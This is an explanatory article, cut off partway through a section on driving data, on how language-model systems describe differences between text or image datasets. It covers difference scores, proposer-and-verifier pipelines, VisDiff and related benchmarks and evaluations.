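# Describing dataset differences and distribution shifts with language models, and testing whether the descriptions are useful

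## Comparing two datasets in words

Describing dataset differences is a machine learning task in which a system receives two collections of texts or images and writes short statements, in ordinary language, that are true more often of items in one collection than of items in the other. These systems rely on large language models, programs that have learned to read and write from very large amounts of text. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) defined the task for text, and *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended it to images. People have applied the procedure to airline reviews, song lyrics, street scenes and chatbot answers.

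A company that runs driverless cars in Boston may want to send part of its fleet to Singapore. Its software learned to recognise pedestrians on Boston streets, so the company would like to know beforehand how the pedestrians in its Singapore camera images differ. Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets*. They cut the pedestrians out of images in nuImages, a public collection of driving images with boxes marked around the pedestrians, and sorted the cut-outs by recorded location into one set from Singapore's Queenstown district and another from Boston's Seaport. A system then proposed and ranked differences between the two sets, and five of its top eight descriptions concerned construction work.

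Counting the labels the company already has would miss any difference that nobody had thought to label. Describing the Singapore images on their own would not help much either, because it takes a comparison with the Boston images to show which facts about Singapore are worth writing down. Truetsch and colleagues point out that without a reference set, a description is either trivial ("there are cars") or grows into an unmanageable inventory.

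### Many questions, two sets

Zhong and colleagues built their 2022 paper on the observation that very different questions can be framed as asking how one set of data, A, differs from another, B. To learn how a model's deployment data (the data it receives in use) differ from its training data, researchers can compare the deployment data (A) with the training data (B). To learn what a single unit inside a neural network responds to, they can compare the inputs that activate it (A) with all other inputs (B). To learn how public opinion has changed, they can compare this year's posts (A) with last year's (B).

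The two datasets can also be inputs that a model gets wrong and inputs that it gets right. Dunlap and colleagues put the photographs that two image classifiers both got wrong in A, and the photographs they got right in B. A slice is a group of inputs that share a describable property, and an error slice is one on which a model does worse than average, so a good description of A here identifies an error slice. Slices can be very specific. In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) look for contexts in which one language model predicts text better than another, and their examples include the "were" in "if you were" and exclamation marks after emotional statements.

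The two datasets can also be the outputs of two models. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, gave prompts from real chatbot users to two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and compared the replies. The share of replies containing a table rose from 0.7% in the stable version to 13.9% in a preview of a newer one, an undocumented change. Comparison can also provide names for clusters of similar documents that software has grouped but not labeled. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a cluster by comparing the documents inside it with those outside.

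Most possible uses lie outside machine learning. For *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) spent nine months collecting 675 comparisons that somebody might plausibly want to make. Only 131 concern machine learning. The others compare, for example, reviews by first-class and economy passengers, essays that received full and partial credit, and doctors' notes on patients with and without pneumonia.

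How the data is split determines what the comparison can find, and the two sets may differ in ways unrelated to the question. Queenstown and Seaport differ in climate as well as in building work, so a comparison of their pedestrians will turn up summer clothes along with work vests. Someone who compares successful start-ups with failed ones will find properties associated with success and may mistake them for its causes. Zhong and colleagues warn that their system discovers only correlations.

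### The difference score

A description is a short statement that is true or false of a single item, such as "mentions lack of legroom" for an airline review. Papers also call it a hypothesis, a predicate or a discovery. "The Singapore images are more varied" may be true of a collection, but it can't be checked against one image, so it isn't a description in this sense.

A description is either true or false of each item, so we can count the items it fits. Its difference score is the share of items in A for which it is true minus the share in B. In an invented example, if "wears a work vest" is true of 12% of the pedestrians in A and 4% of those in B, its difference score is 0.12 − 0.04 = 0.08. The score runs from −1 to 1. Zero means the description is equally common in both sets, and a negative score means it fits B better. For the tables in the Gemini replies, the score is 0.139 − 0.007,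 or about 0.13.

In their 2023 paper Zhong and colleagues write the same quantity as

$$V(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim A}[T(h,x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim B}[T(h,x)]$$

where *h* is the description, *x* is an item, and *T(h,x)* is the certainty, from 0 to 1, that *h* is true of *x*. The two expectations are averages over A and over B. Fractional values leave room for doubtful cases; the researchers obtained them by asking three paid annotators how certain they were and averaging the answers. They call V the validity of the description.

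Is 0.08 a lot? That depends on what the sets are. Let A be the 100 images that a model got wrong and B the 900 that it got right. Then 12% of A is 12 images and 4% of B is 36, so the description picks out a slice of 48 images, and the model is wrong on 12 of them. Its error rate on the slice is 25%, against 10% overall. A score that looks small can mark a slice on which the model does very badly. (With errors in A and correct answers in B, a score above zero always means that the model does worse on the slice than on average.)

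Kempf and colleagues compare pairs of replies, one from each model. They object that scoring a behaviour by its difference in frequency mixes how often it appears with how reliably it points to one model. A habit that appears in 8% of pairs, always in the same model, scores 0.08. So does a habit that appears in every pair but in the expected model only 54% of the time, since 0.54 − 0.46 = 0.08. The first habit identifies the model whenever it appears, while the second is barely better than chance. Kempf and colleagues therefore report the two quantities separately.

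Asking people about every description and every item would cost too much, so models do most of the checking. For text, a language model reads the item and answers whether the description is true of it. For images, a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, checks the description against the image. Some of these models, such as LLaVA and Qwen3-VL, take in an image and write text about it. OpenAI's CLIP instead produces embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts or images so that similar items get similar numbers. CLIP places pictures and sentences in one common space, so a program can measure how close "wears a work vest" is to a photograph, usually by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings.

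To test a system, researchers often build two datasets whose true difference they know in advance. Someone then has to decide whether, say, "construction workers" counts as a match for "people in high-visibility clothing". A language model can also do this marking, and is then called a model judge. Truetsch and colleagues checked theirs by hand on more than 1,000 descriptions, each marked 0, 0.5 or 1. The judge and the human gave the same mark 80.3% of the time, and the average error was 0.104, so where they disagreed it was mostly by half a mark. That is decent agreement, but they still differed on about one description in five, which adds some uncertainty to every accuracy figure based on such a judge.

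### What people did before

Engineers worried about distribution shift long before language models could describe it. The term means a difference between a model's training data and the data it is later used on. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han et al., 2026) divides it into three kinds. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right label for any given input stays the same, as when more pedestrians wear work vests. In label shift, the mix of labels changes but each class looks the same, as when cyclists become more common relative to pedestrians. In concept shift, the right label for the same input changes, as the answer to "Which team does Messi play for?" did in 2023. Descriptions of the inputs alone cannot reveal a pure concept shift, because the inputs don't change.

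The standard tool for noticing a shift is a statistical test. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared many versions of such a test on images. Each version compresses every image into a smaller set of numbers, then tests whether the numbers from the two datasets could plausibly come from a single distribution. Compressing with an already trained classifier worked best. An engineer who runs such a test learns that something has changed. The paper also tried to show what had changed, by training a second classifier to tell old images from new ones and picking out the images it most confidently classified as new. Somebody still has to look at these images and work out what they have in common.

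The usual way to describe a change in a table of numbers is to compare each column's average before and after. Kulinski and Inouye (2022) argue in *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts* that averages can miss the important part of a change, and that a list of over a hundred shifted averages is unreadable. They instead compute a map that moves the old data onto the new, and keep it readable by letting it change only a few columns or by moving whole clusters at a time. This suits data whose columns are meaningful to people. Because individual pixels aren't, for images they show pairs of pictures, before and after, which leaves more of the interpretation to the viewer. Babbar, Guo and Rudin (2024) write in *What is different between these datasets?* that "knowing whether changes have occurred is not good enough". Much of their toolbox relies on revealing examples, such as a typical case that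 is common in one dataset and scarce in the other.

People who study text have mostly used word lists to compare collections. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) described such lists as common in research that treats text as data. The simplest method subtracts each word's share of one collection from its share of the other. *Generalized Word Shift Graphs* (Gallagher, Frank and colleagues, 2020) explains that this works poorly on its own because common words crowd the top of the list. If "the" rises from 5% of all words to 5.5%, it moves by half a percentage point, while a word that rises from zero to 0.1% moves by only a tenth of a point, even though the rare word is probably the interesting one. The difference score is the same subtraction applied to descriptions instead of words, so it also favours properties that are common to begin with.

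Various weightings reduce the problem for words, and tools such as *Scattertext* (2017) plot the words of two collections against each other so that readers can look for outliers. Word lists are still in use. *Svarna* (2026), a workbench for Modern Greek, lets users pick two registers, such as parliamentary speech and subtitles, and lists the words most characteristic of each. Such lists take little computation, and anyone can check them by recounting the words.

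Topic models group words that tend to occur together, so a researcher can compare how much of each topic two collections contain. But each topic is only a list of words, and someone has to decide what it is about. Modern embeddings take context into account but, as Jiang and colleagues note, they are less interpretable, because a reader can't tell what any single number in an embedding means.

A sentence can express a property that no single word does. For example, Zhong and colleagues note that a description about mentioning family is true of "My daughter loves me", although the word "family" never appears in it. A reader can also check whether a description is true of a new item. But sentences are less precise than numbers. Zhong and colleagues remark in the 2022 paper that everyone agrees on what the number 7 means, but annotators from different social backgrounds disagree about whether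 a sentence is offensive. The same description can therefore get different scores from different readers. Two large datasets also usually differ in more ways than one short sentence can describe, so systems return a ranked list of descriptions.

### True, explanatory, needed

If the system returns "wears a work vest" for Singapore, we can check whether that is true by counting the images that fit the description. These should preferably be images that weren't used to generate it, because with enough candidate descriptions, some will fit a small sample by luck.

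Rabanser and colleagues observe that data shift all the time in practice, and that the change is often benign. The company's software may recognise people in work vests as well as it recognises anyone else. The description would then be true but explain none of the software's errors in Singapore. Counting vests can't settle this, so the company has to measure the software's accuracy on people wearing them.

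A description can be accurate without being useful. Zhong and colleagues imagine a user who compares high-scoring with low-scoring essays to learn about writing style. "Achieves higher scores" gets a perfect difference score of 1 but is useless to that user. They call the missing quality relevance and have raters score it. Even a relevant description may add nothing to what people already know, or have no bearing on any decision they have to make. The 2022 paper leaves stakeholders to judge whether a shift is severe enough to act on. In the driving example, Truetsch and colleagues suggest that the Singapore descriptions could prompt engineers to test how well their software detects construction workers and to ask whether building sites bring hazards of their own. That seems sensible, but the fleet is hypothetical, and no operator had to make a decision based on those descriptions.

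## Proposing descriptions and checking them on text

The difference score is used to evaluate descriptions that have already been written. Finding good candidates is harder, because there are too many possible descriptions to score them all. Zhong and colleagues (2022) split the work between two models, and many later systems do the same in some form. A proposer reads a few texts from each dataset and suggests descriptions. A verifier then checks each description on many more texts, and the system ranks the descriptions by how well they separate the two datasets.

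### Proposing from ten texts

The proposer was GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020. It could handle only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so the researchers showed it five texts from dataset A and five from dataset B. The prompt ended with the unfinished sentence "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1", where group 1 was dataset A. GPT-3's completion became a candidate description.

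Without further control, GPT-3 would typically continue with "is more positive, while sentences from group 0 are ungrammatical". This makes two claims, and the verifier can't check the second on a single text because it is about B as a whole. The researchers therefore barred GPT-3 from writing words like "group" and cut it off at the first comma or full stop.

The researchers also had to decide which texts to include in the prompts, because two datasets usually overlap. Even if this year's posts mention layoffs more often than last year's, most may not mention them, and five random posts could easily miss the subject. So the researchers trained a smaller language model, RoBERTa-Large, to guess which dataset each text came from, and preferred the texts it was most confident about. They sampled separately from the most confident 5%, the most confident 20%, and all texts. For each of these three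 settings, they built ten prompts from different random texts and took two continuations per prompt, which gave 3 × 10 × 2 = 60 candidates.

### Checking on 400 pairs

Ten texts are a poor basis for a claim about two datasets. For example, if a description fits 60% of A and 40% of B, and we draw five texts at random from each, then about 37% of the time it will fit at least as many of B's five as of A's. An accidental property, such as a mention of Tuesday, may also separate those ten texts perfectly. A more capable proposer wouldn't solve this, since the information it needs isn't in the prompt. Choosing distinctive texts helps, but the remaining texts still have to be used, and with GPT-3 they could only be used in a separate check.

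For that check the researchers defined a good description as one that tells us which of two texts came from which dataset. Draw a text *a* from A and a text *b* from B, and ask which of them the description *h* fits better. The score is

$$\mathrm{CA}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim A,\; b \sim B}\,[f_h(a,b)]$$

where *f* is 1 if people judge that *h* fits *a* more than *b*, and 0 otherwise. CA stands for classification accuracy. A description that always points to the text from A scores 1, and one that does no better than a coin scores 0.5.

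In practice a question-answering model called UnifiedQA stood in for the people. It received two sentences, labelled A and B, and a question such as "Is it true that sentence A is more positive?" A model like this may lean towards "yes" whatever the sentences are, or favour the one that comes first. The researchers corrected for this by asking about each pair twice, with the sentences swapped the second time. If *Q(a, b)* is 1 when the model answers "yes" with *a* in first place, and 0 when it answers "no", the corrected judgement is

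$$\hat f_h(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,Q_h(a,b) - Q_h(b,a) + 1\,]$$

A description scores 1 if the verifier answers "yes" and then "no" when the texts are swapped, and 0 if it answers "no" and then "yes". The same answer both times scores 0.5, because the verifier has failed to distinguish the texts. Without the swap, a verifier that always answered "yes" would give every description a perfect score instead of 0.5.

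If the verifier answers "yes" exactly when the description is true of the first text and false of the second, this score is ½ plus half the difference score. The invented work-vest description, with its difference score of 0.08, would get 0.54.

The system estimated each candidate's score from 400 random pairs, for a total of 48,000 questions per comparison of two datasets, and returned the five best descriptions. For the description that fits 60% of A and 40% of B, the estimate from 400 pairs would be 0.60, give or take about 0.02, if the verifier answers correctly, so chance is very unlikely to reverse the result.

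### Training examples made backwards

GPT-3 and UnifiedQA were general models, and nobody had collected examples for training them to propose or verify descriptions. Zhong and colleagues created their own examples, starting with the descriptions. They wrote ten, then gave GPT-3 five at a time and asked for more, keeping new ones until they had 302. These included "contains the word 'yay' at the end of the sentence" and "supports universal healthcare".

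GPT-3 then wrote 15 texts to fit each description. For "loves school" it tended to write "I love school", which would teach a model only to match words, so the researchers listed forbidden words for each description. A better example was "My advisor is really helpful and I learned a lot." The researchers mostly reused texts written for other descriptions as examples that did not fit. But a random text may well fit a description like "uses past tense", so in such cases they wrote an opposite description ("uses future tense") and used its texts. Three paid annotators judged whether each text fitted its description, and the majority decided. Where fewer than five texts passed, the researchers wrote the rest by hand.

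They fine-tuned both models (trained them further) on this collection. The proposer learned to produce a description from five texts that fit it and five that don't. The verifier learned to answer "yes" when the fitting text came first and "no" when it came second. These examples are much cleaner than real data, where many texts in A don't fit even the best description. Picking distinctive texts for the prompt probably also helped by making real comparisons more like the training examples.

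### The test on 54 datasets

The researchers tested the method on 54 datasets that people had already divided into two classes, such as spam and ordinary messages. Each dataset came with one or more human-written descriptions of one class. The system had to describe how that class differed from the other, and the researchers compared its five best descriptions with the human ones. They rated all 1,350 descriptions themselves, without knowing which version of the system had produced each one. The table counts the datasets for which at least one of the five descriptions had the same meaning as a human description, or a similar meaning. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

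| Proposer | Verifier | Same meaning | Close | Total of 54 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 13B, not fine-tuned | no | 4 | 0 | 4 (7%) |
| GPT-3 13B, not fine-tuned | yes | 11 | 6 | 17 (31%) |
| GPT-3 13B, fine-tuned | yes | 22 | 11 | 33 (61%) |
| GPT-3 175B, fine-tuned | yes | 31 | 10 | 41 (76%) |
| The 302 training descriptions only | yes | 5 | 5 | 10 (19%) |

The last row is a control for the possibility that a fine-tuned proposer repeats the 302 descriptions from its training, some of which would be right by luck. The researchers tested a proposer that could only offer these descriptions and let the verifier pick among them. It got 10 datasets right, against 33 for the fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter model, so repetition can't explain most of that model's success.

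With the verifier added, the untuned proposer succeeded on 17 datasets instead of 4. The verifier was fine-tuned, so the gain doesn't come only from checking more texts. The table has no result for a fine-tuned proposer without a verifier, which the researchers say they lacked the resources to test systematically. They report only that the fine-tuned proposer still sometimes gave unrelated descriptions, repeated its training data, or produced "rants" based on one text, and that the verifier helped remove these. The evidence for keeping the verifier once the proposer is fine-tuned is therefore weaker than the jump from 7% to 61% suggests.

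The 76% figure also allows the system five attempts. When only the top-ranked description counted, the best system matched the human description or came close on 32 datasets (59%). Some of its failures were nearly right, such as "is a Twitter hate-rant" for texts that people had described as offensive. Others were strange, such as describing questions that ask about an entity as containing "a word that rhymes with 'tree'".

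### What it found in well-known datasets

Two of the failures were arguably successes. Both came from SUBJ, a 2004 dataset that several recent papers had used simply to test whether models can tell subjective from objective sentences. The system described the "objective" class as "is a plot summary of a film" and the "subjective" class as "is a quote from a film review". Both descriptions were rated as unrelated to the human ones. Zhong and colleagues then checked the 2004 paper and found that the objective sentences came from plot summaries on IMDb and the subjective ones from reviews on Rotten Tomatoes. The system's descriptions were more accurate than the human ones, but the benchmark could only score them by how well they matched the human ones.

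The MNLI dataset tests whether a model can judge if a statement follows from a passage or contradicts it. The researchers gave the system the statements without the passages. It described the contradicting ones with "contains a negative statement" and "has a negative verb". A model can exploit this pattern by answering "contradiction" whenever it sees "not" or "never", without reading the passage. Other researchers had reported this flaw in 2018, so finding it again was a useful test of the method.

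For a collection of text messages sorted into spam and non-spam, the system described the spam with the phrase "has a higher number of hyperlinks". To test whether this difference mattered to a model, the researchers trained a classifier on the collection. It reached 99% accuracy on messages of the same kind. They then gave it ten messages of their own about research, each containing a link, and it marked all ten as spam. When they removed the links, it marked all ten as ordinary. Ten messages is a small sample, but the change in all ten labels ties the description to the classifier's actual mistakes. By the researchers' own account, the verifier recognised links less reliably than a simple rule would, and the much larger proposer contributed most to finding the difference.

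The system also described shifts between datasets made for the same task. For example, SNLI has the same purpose as MNLI but draws on image captions, and the system's description was that SNLI texts describe a picture. In another test, the system named clusters of Wikipedia sentences. For each of ten clusters, one of the researchers read 20 sentences, wrote a description, and then picked the best of the system's five. Based on paid annotators' judgements, the system's chosen descriptions had an average accuracy of 0.80 and the researcher's own had 0.77. The system's score reflects the researcher's choices as well as its own output.

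### Longer prompts and newer models

GPT-3's input limit forced it to work from ten texts, but Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro takes about a million tokens, enough to hold many whole datasets. In *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text*, Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal (2025) used Gemini on 200 abstracts of econometrics papers, which one team member had sorted by whether they matched that person's research interests. They put half the abstracts into a single prompt and asked for themes that distinguished the two groups. Gemini proposed five, each with a scale from 0 to 3, and another team member scored the other 100 abstracts by hand.

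The researchers report support for four of the five themes. The clearest was a focus on causal effects, with an average score of 1.45 in one group and 0.24 in the other. A theme about microeconomics is more doubtful because the gap between the two groups in the human scores is only about 1.7 times its standard error, and Gemini's scores for the same abstracts show a gap in the opposite direction.

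Gemini had read all the texts it was describing, but the differences it found tended to be slightly larger in those texts than in ones it hadn't seen, because some of what it picked up was peculiar to the sample. Modarressi and colleagues therefore insist on using separate data for proposal and validation. In 2022 the proposer needed a verifier because it could see so little of the data. A proposer that sees all of it still needs one to catch patterns that won't hold in new texts.

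Reading more texts doesn't seem to make the proposals much better, either. In *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, Xu, Liu and Ai (2026) planted known differences in summaries of US Congress bills and asked a model to name them directly, with no verifier, after reading 25, 50 or 100 texts from each side. Neither adding texts nor replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.4 brought consistent improvement. In the most balanced version of the test, direct prompting with 100 texts a side scored 0.32 out of 1 for similarity to the planted differences. A method that first finds differences numerically across the whole collection and then has a model name them scored 0.56. A model given examples of exactly the right contrast scored 0.75, so most of the difficulty lay in finding the contrast rather than describing it. Nobody seems to have repeated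 the test with the stronger models that have come out since GPT-5.4.

Other work suggests why a long prompt isn't enough. Comparing two datasets means combining weak evidence from many places. In *LongBench Pro* (2026), a test of how well models use long documents, models scored 7 to 11 points lower on tasks that required the whole document than on tasks that required looking up one passage. Jiang and colleagues hid ten texts with unusual combinations of properties, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones, and asked a model to list surprising correlations. Whether the model found the hidden combinations depended on the order of the texts. This task involved only one dataset, but a proposer reading two long lists could well have the same trouble.

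Some systems don't use a verifier. *VERBA* (Doda, Javaji and Zhu, 2025) shows a language model a sample of tabular inputs with the outputs of two simple classifiers, and the model writes one account of how the classifiers differ. To test the account, another model reads it and predicts one classifier's outputs from the other's. These predictions were right up to about 80% of the time for pairs of classifiers that disagreed on 20 to 25% of inputs, but copying the known classifier's outputs would be right 75 to 80% of the time. The accounts therefore add little overall, though they carry some information, since the predictions were often right where the classifiers disagreed and copying would always be wrong.

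Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) kept both stages but made them stricter in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. Their proposer reads 20 pairs of replies, each with one from an original model and one from a modified version, and writes one description of the difference. The verifier then scores how well new replies match the description, one at a time and without being told which model wrote them, so the researchers don't need to correct for the order of replies. They report how often a random reply from the model expected to match better outscores a random reply from the other, which is the same as the 2022 objective. They also adjust for the number of descriptions tested.

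To test the system, Pope and colleagues secretly told a model to adopt one of 36 personas, and ran each persona four times. At least one description identified the persona in every run, but each run had up to 35 chances to do so, and on average 65% of them succeeded. Real modifications were harder. When they compared a model with a version whose stored facts had been edited, the proposer wrote 135 descriptions for one collection of prompts, and on average only 41 passed the check. The other 94 described either no real difference or one too small for the verifier to detect.

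## Describing differences between sets of images

GPT-3 could read its ten texts directly, but images need an extra step because a proposer has to compare dozens of them, and vision-language models in 2023 mostly handled one image at a time. Dunlap and colleagues tried three ways of proposing differences between image sets and three ways of verifying them. They called the best combination VisDiff, and several later systems build on it.

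### Proposing from forty images

Each proposer works from 20 random images of dataset A and 20 of dataset B. In VisDiff, the vision-language model BLIP-2 first writes a short caption for each image, such as "a cowboy riding a bucking horse at a rodeo". GPT-4 then reads the 40 captions, without seeing the images, and lists ten concepts that are more likely to be true of A. The prompt requires phrases like "baby animals" rather than "presence of baby animals", and "realistic images" rather than "more realistic images". Comparatives wouldn't work because the verifier will check each phrase against one image at a time, with no second image for comparison.

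Captions may leave out the detail that matters, so the researchers also tried showing the images directly to LLaVA-1.5 and to GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. They pasted all 40 images into one picture, in four rows of ten with set A in the top half, and asked the model how the two halves differed. This avoids losing detail in captioning, but it shrinks each image to a small tile.

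The remaining proposer uses arithmetic. BLIP-2 embeds the images, and the system subtracts the average embedding of B's sample from that of A's:

$$d = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{a \in S_A} e_a \;-\; \frac{1}{20}\sum_{b \in S_B} e_b$$

BLIP-2's language component then describes *d* as if it were the embedding of an image. This works when A has something that B lacks. For example, subtracting ordinary pictures from clipart leaves something like "clipart", but subtracting dogs from cats doesn't leave anything that has a name.

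Each proposer runs three times on fresh samples and suggests ten descriptions each time, for 30 candidates in total.

### Three verifiers

The verifier checks these candidates against every image in both sets. LLaVA-1.5 can do this by taking an image as input and classifying whether it contains what the candidate describes. Vicuna-1.5, a text-only language model, can do the same from BLIP-2's caption of the image. Both output yes or no, which gives an ordinary difference score. CLIP instead gives the cosine similarity *s(x, h)* between the embeddings of the image *x* and the description *h*.

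To turn these similarities into one score per candidate, Dunlap and colleagues use the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". If we draw an image *a* from A and an image *b* from B at random, the AUROC is the probability that the description is closer to *a* than to *b*, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}(h) = P\big(s(a,h) > s(b,h)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(s(a,h) = s(b,h)\big)$$

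This is the same idea as Zhong and colleagues' score for text, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. With yes-or-no answers, it would equal 0.5 plus half the difference score.

### VisDiffBench

To find out which combination worked best, the researchers built VisDiffBench, a set of 187 pairs of image sets with known differences. For 150 of the pairs, GPT-4 wrote two contrasting sentences, and Bing's image search supplied the top 100 images for each. The researchers split these pairs evenly into easy, medium and hard. One easy pair contrasts dogs playing in a park with cats playing in a park, and one medium pair contrasts SUVs with sedans on a road. Hard pairs include men wearing Rolex watches and men wearing Omega watches, and people practising yoga in the mountains and people meditating there. The other 37 pairs compare photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled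 images, with versions in another style or setting, such as sketches, origami or scenes at dusk.

A search query doesn't always describe the images it returns. For example, a search for a cat to the left of a dog often returns cats on the right. The researchers therefore had three annotators look at each pair. On average, the annotators judged that 96% of the reference answers were correct and 93% were the best description of the difference.

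GPT-4 marks each description 1 if it matches the reference answer, 0.5 if it is too broad or too narrow, and 0 otherwise. Top-1 accuracy is the average mark of the highest-ranked description, and top-5 accuracy is the average of the best mark among the top five. Because of the half marks, an accuracy of 0.61 doesn't mean 61% of the answers were fully right. The table gives top-1 accuracy.

| Proposer | Verifier | Style and setting | Easy | Medium | Hard |
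|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracted embeddings (BLIP-2) | CLIP | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Image grid (LLaVA-1.5) | CLIP | 0.27 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Image grid (GPT-4V) | CLIP | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Captions (BLIP-2 and GPT-4) | CLIP | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Captions (BLIP-2 and GPT-4) | LLaVA-1.5, from images | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| Captions (BLIP-2 and GPT-4) | Vicuna-1.5, from captions | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.31 |

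VisDiff combines captions and CLIP. In 2023, its top-1 scores were 88%, 75% and 61% on easy, medium and hard pairs of image sets, and its top-5 scores were 99%, 86% and 80%.

With the same proposer, CLIP did far better than the other verifiers on hard pairs. Dunlap and colleagues attribute this to its continuous scores. A verifier that answers yes or no treats all images with the same answer as equal, while a similarity score preserves differences of degree, which may be all that distinguishes two very similar sets. This explanation is plausible, but the verifiers are also different models, so LLaVA-1.5 and Vicuna-1.5 may have been worse at the task for other reasons. Using the AUROC in particular matters much less, since accuracy on hard pairs only fell from 0.61 to 0.60 when the researchers instead ranked candidates by the difference between average CLIP similarities.

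CLIP also takes little compute, because it embeds each image only once. Comparing a new description with all the images then takes one more embedding and some simple arithmetic. Checking 30 candidate descriptions on 1,000 images takes 1,030 embeddings, while a question-answering model has to answer 30,000 questions. This matters because VisDiff finds the right difference more often when it has more candidates to check.

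CLIP handles positions badly as a verifier, so a description like "a plant to the left of the couch" tends to rank too low. Small changes in wording can also change the similarity considerably. In a comparison of birds with aeroplanes, "Images of seagulls in flight" scored higher than the more general "birds in flight". Dunlap and colleagues attribute this to outliers among the similarities, but that seems doubtful because the AUROC depends only on the order of the similarities, so an extreme value counts no more than a moderately high one. The wording may be a more likely cause.

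The evidence for using captions is weaker than the evidence for using CLIP. Captions clearly beat the LLaVA grid, but GPT-4V did better than captions on the easy pairs and the style pairs, equally well on the medium ones and only slightly worse on the hard ones. The researchers chose captions partly because GPT-4V cost more. LLaVA-1.5's captions were almost ten times as long as BLIP-2's, but accuracy on hard pairs was lower with them (0.51, compared with 0.61 for BLIP-2's). Short captions do miss some details, though. For example, BLIP-2's were too generic to distinguish cupcakes topped with buttercream from cupcakes topped with fondant.

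Removing the verifier lowered top-1 accuracy on hard pairs from 0.61 to 0.54, and top-5 accuracy from 0.80 to 0.68. Zhong and colleagues saw a much larger gain from a verifier on text, but their proposer was GPT-3, which was much weaker than GPT-4.

The annotators also wrote down their own differences, usually one or two per pair, and 76% of the reference answers matched something they had written. VisDiff's top-1 accuracy over all 187 pairs works out to about 75%. VisDiff therefore seems to have been about as good as an ordinary person at this task, though the comparison is rough because the annotators decided for themselves what counted as a match. But the task was easy in one respect. Flora, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) point out in *LatentDiff* that nearly every image in one set differs from those in the other, while real differences often affect only a small share of the images.

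### Differences nobody knew in advance

Dunlap and colleagues also used VisDiff in a case with no reference answer, comparing images that two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion had made from the same prompts. According to VisDiff, version 2 used more vibrant colours and produced more images with frames or borders. A simple program can measure both properties, so the researchers could check the descriptions without relying on CLIP. On prompts not used to propose the differences, average colour saturation was 98.0 for version 2 and 93.5 for version 1. Long, straight white lines, a sign of a border, appeared in 13.6% of version 2's images and 5.4% of version 1's. The difference in borders was previously unknown.

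The researchers also used VisDiff to compare photographs that people remember well with photographs that people forget. Its descriptions of the memorable ones included close-ups of people and humorous elements, and its descriptions of the forgettable ones included landscapes and cityscapes. The researchers then took the top 25 descriptions of each group and used CLIP to match each test image to the closest of the 50. This correctly classified 89.8% of the images as memorable or forgettable. Together, the descriptions therefore contain most of the information needed to tell the two groups apart, although no single description would be enough.

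In *Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models*, Dunlap, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) extended the method to identify which prompts produce a difference such as "images with frames". Their system, CompCon, first looks for a visual feature that one image generator produces more often than another. GPT-4o then describes what the prompts that trigger the feature have in common. To test this description, the system collects new prompts that fit it, checks how many of them trigger the feature, and revises the description over several rounds. They found that the generator PixArt adds flames when a prompt mentions strong emotions, while SDXL-Lightning does not. PixArt also produced images with wet streets for prompts about sadness and solitude.

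*ImageSet2Text* (Riccio, Galati and colleagues, 2025) describes each set separately before comparing them. The system generates a question about ten random images, such as what colours appear in a desert landscape, and summarises the answers as a guess about the whole set. It then uses CLIP to check the guess on all the images, starting with a general version ("warm color") before trying a specific one ("golden yellow"). It adds confirmed facts to a graph and uses gaps in the graph to choose the next question. When the researchers gave the two finished graphs to VisDiff's proposer in place of captions, top-1 accuracy rose from 0.88 to 0.90, from 0.75 to 0.77, and from 0.61 to 0.66.

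With 50 pairs at each level, these gains amount to 1, 1 and 2.5 pairs, so they are suggestive at best. The method keeps a fact only if CLIP detects it in at least 80% of a set's images. This threshold suits VisDiffBench, where nearly every image fits the reference answer. But most pedestrians in the Singapore images are not construction workers, so the method would leave "wears a work vest" out of the graph.

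### Driving data

VisDiffBench contains few street scenes, and most of its images come from web searches, which tend to return clear, well-lit pictures. Truetsch and colleagues built AD-Diff Bench to test the same procedure on images for autonomous driving. A typical street image shows many people and vehicles, and comparing whole images produces descriptions like "3 more people with red shirts", which are hard to add up across thousands of images. The researchers therefore compared one object at a time. They cropped each object with some of its surroundings, because some differences depend on context, and drew a red box around the object so a model could pick it out in a crowd.

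They collected the images in three ways:

- The web-scraped split has 180 pairs of sets, each with 100 images per set from Bing. It covers six kinds of object, including pedestrians, bicycles and traffic signs, at three levels of difficulty.
- The annotation-filtered split has 60 pairs from three collections recorded by cars (KITTI, nuImages and Waymo's). The researchers sorted these images by labels that people had already attached, which gives very clean sets of 10 to 8,000 images. Some of the differences are hard even for people to see, such as a parked car against a stopped car with its driver inside.
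- The CLIP-filtered split has 80 pairs from the same collections. One set holds the 100 cut-outs that CLIP rated closest to a keyword, and the other holds 100 random cut-outs of the same kind of object.

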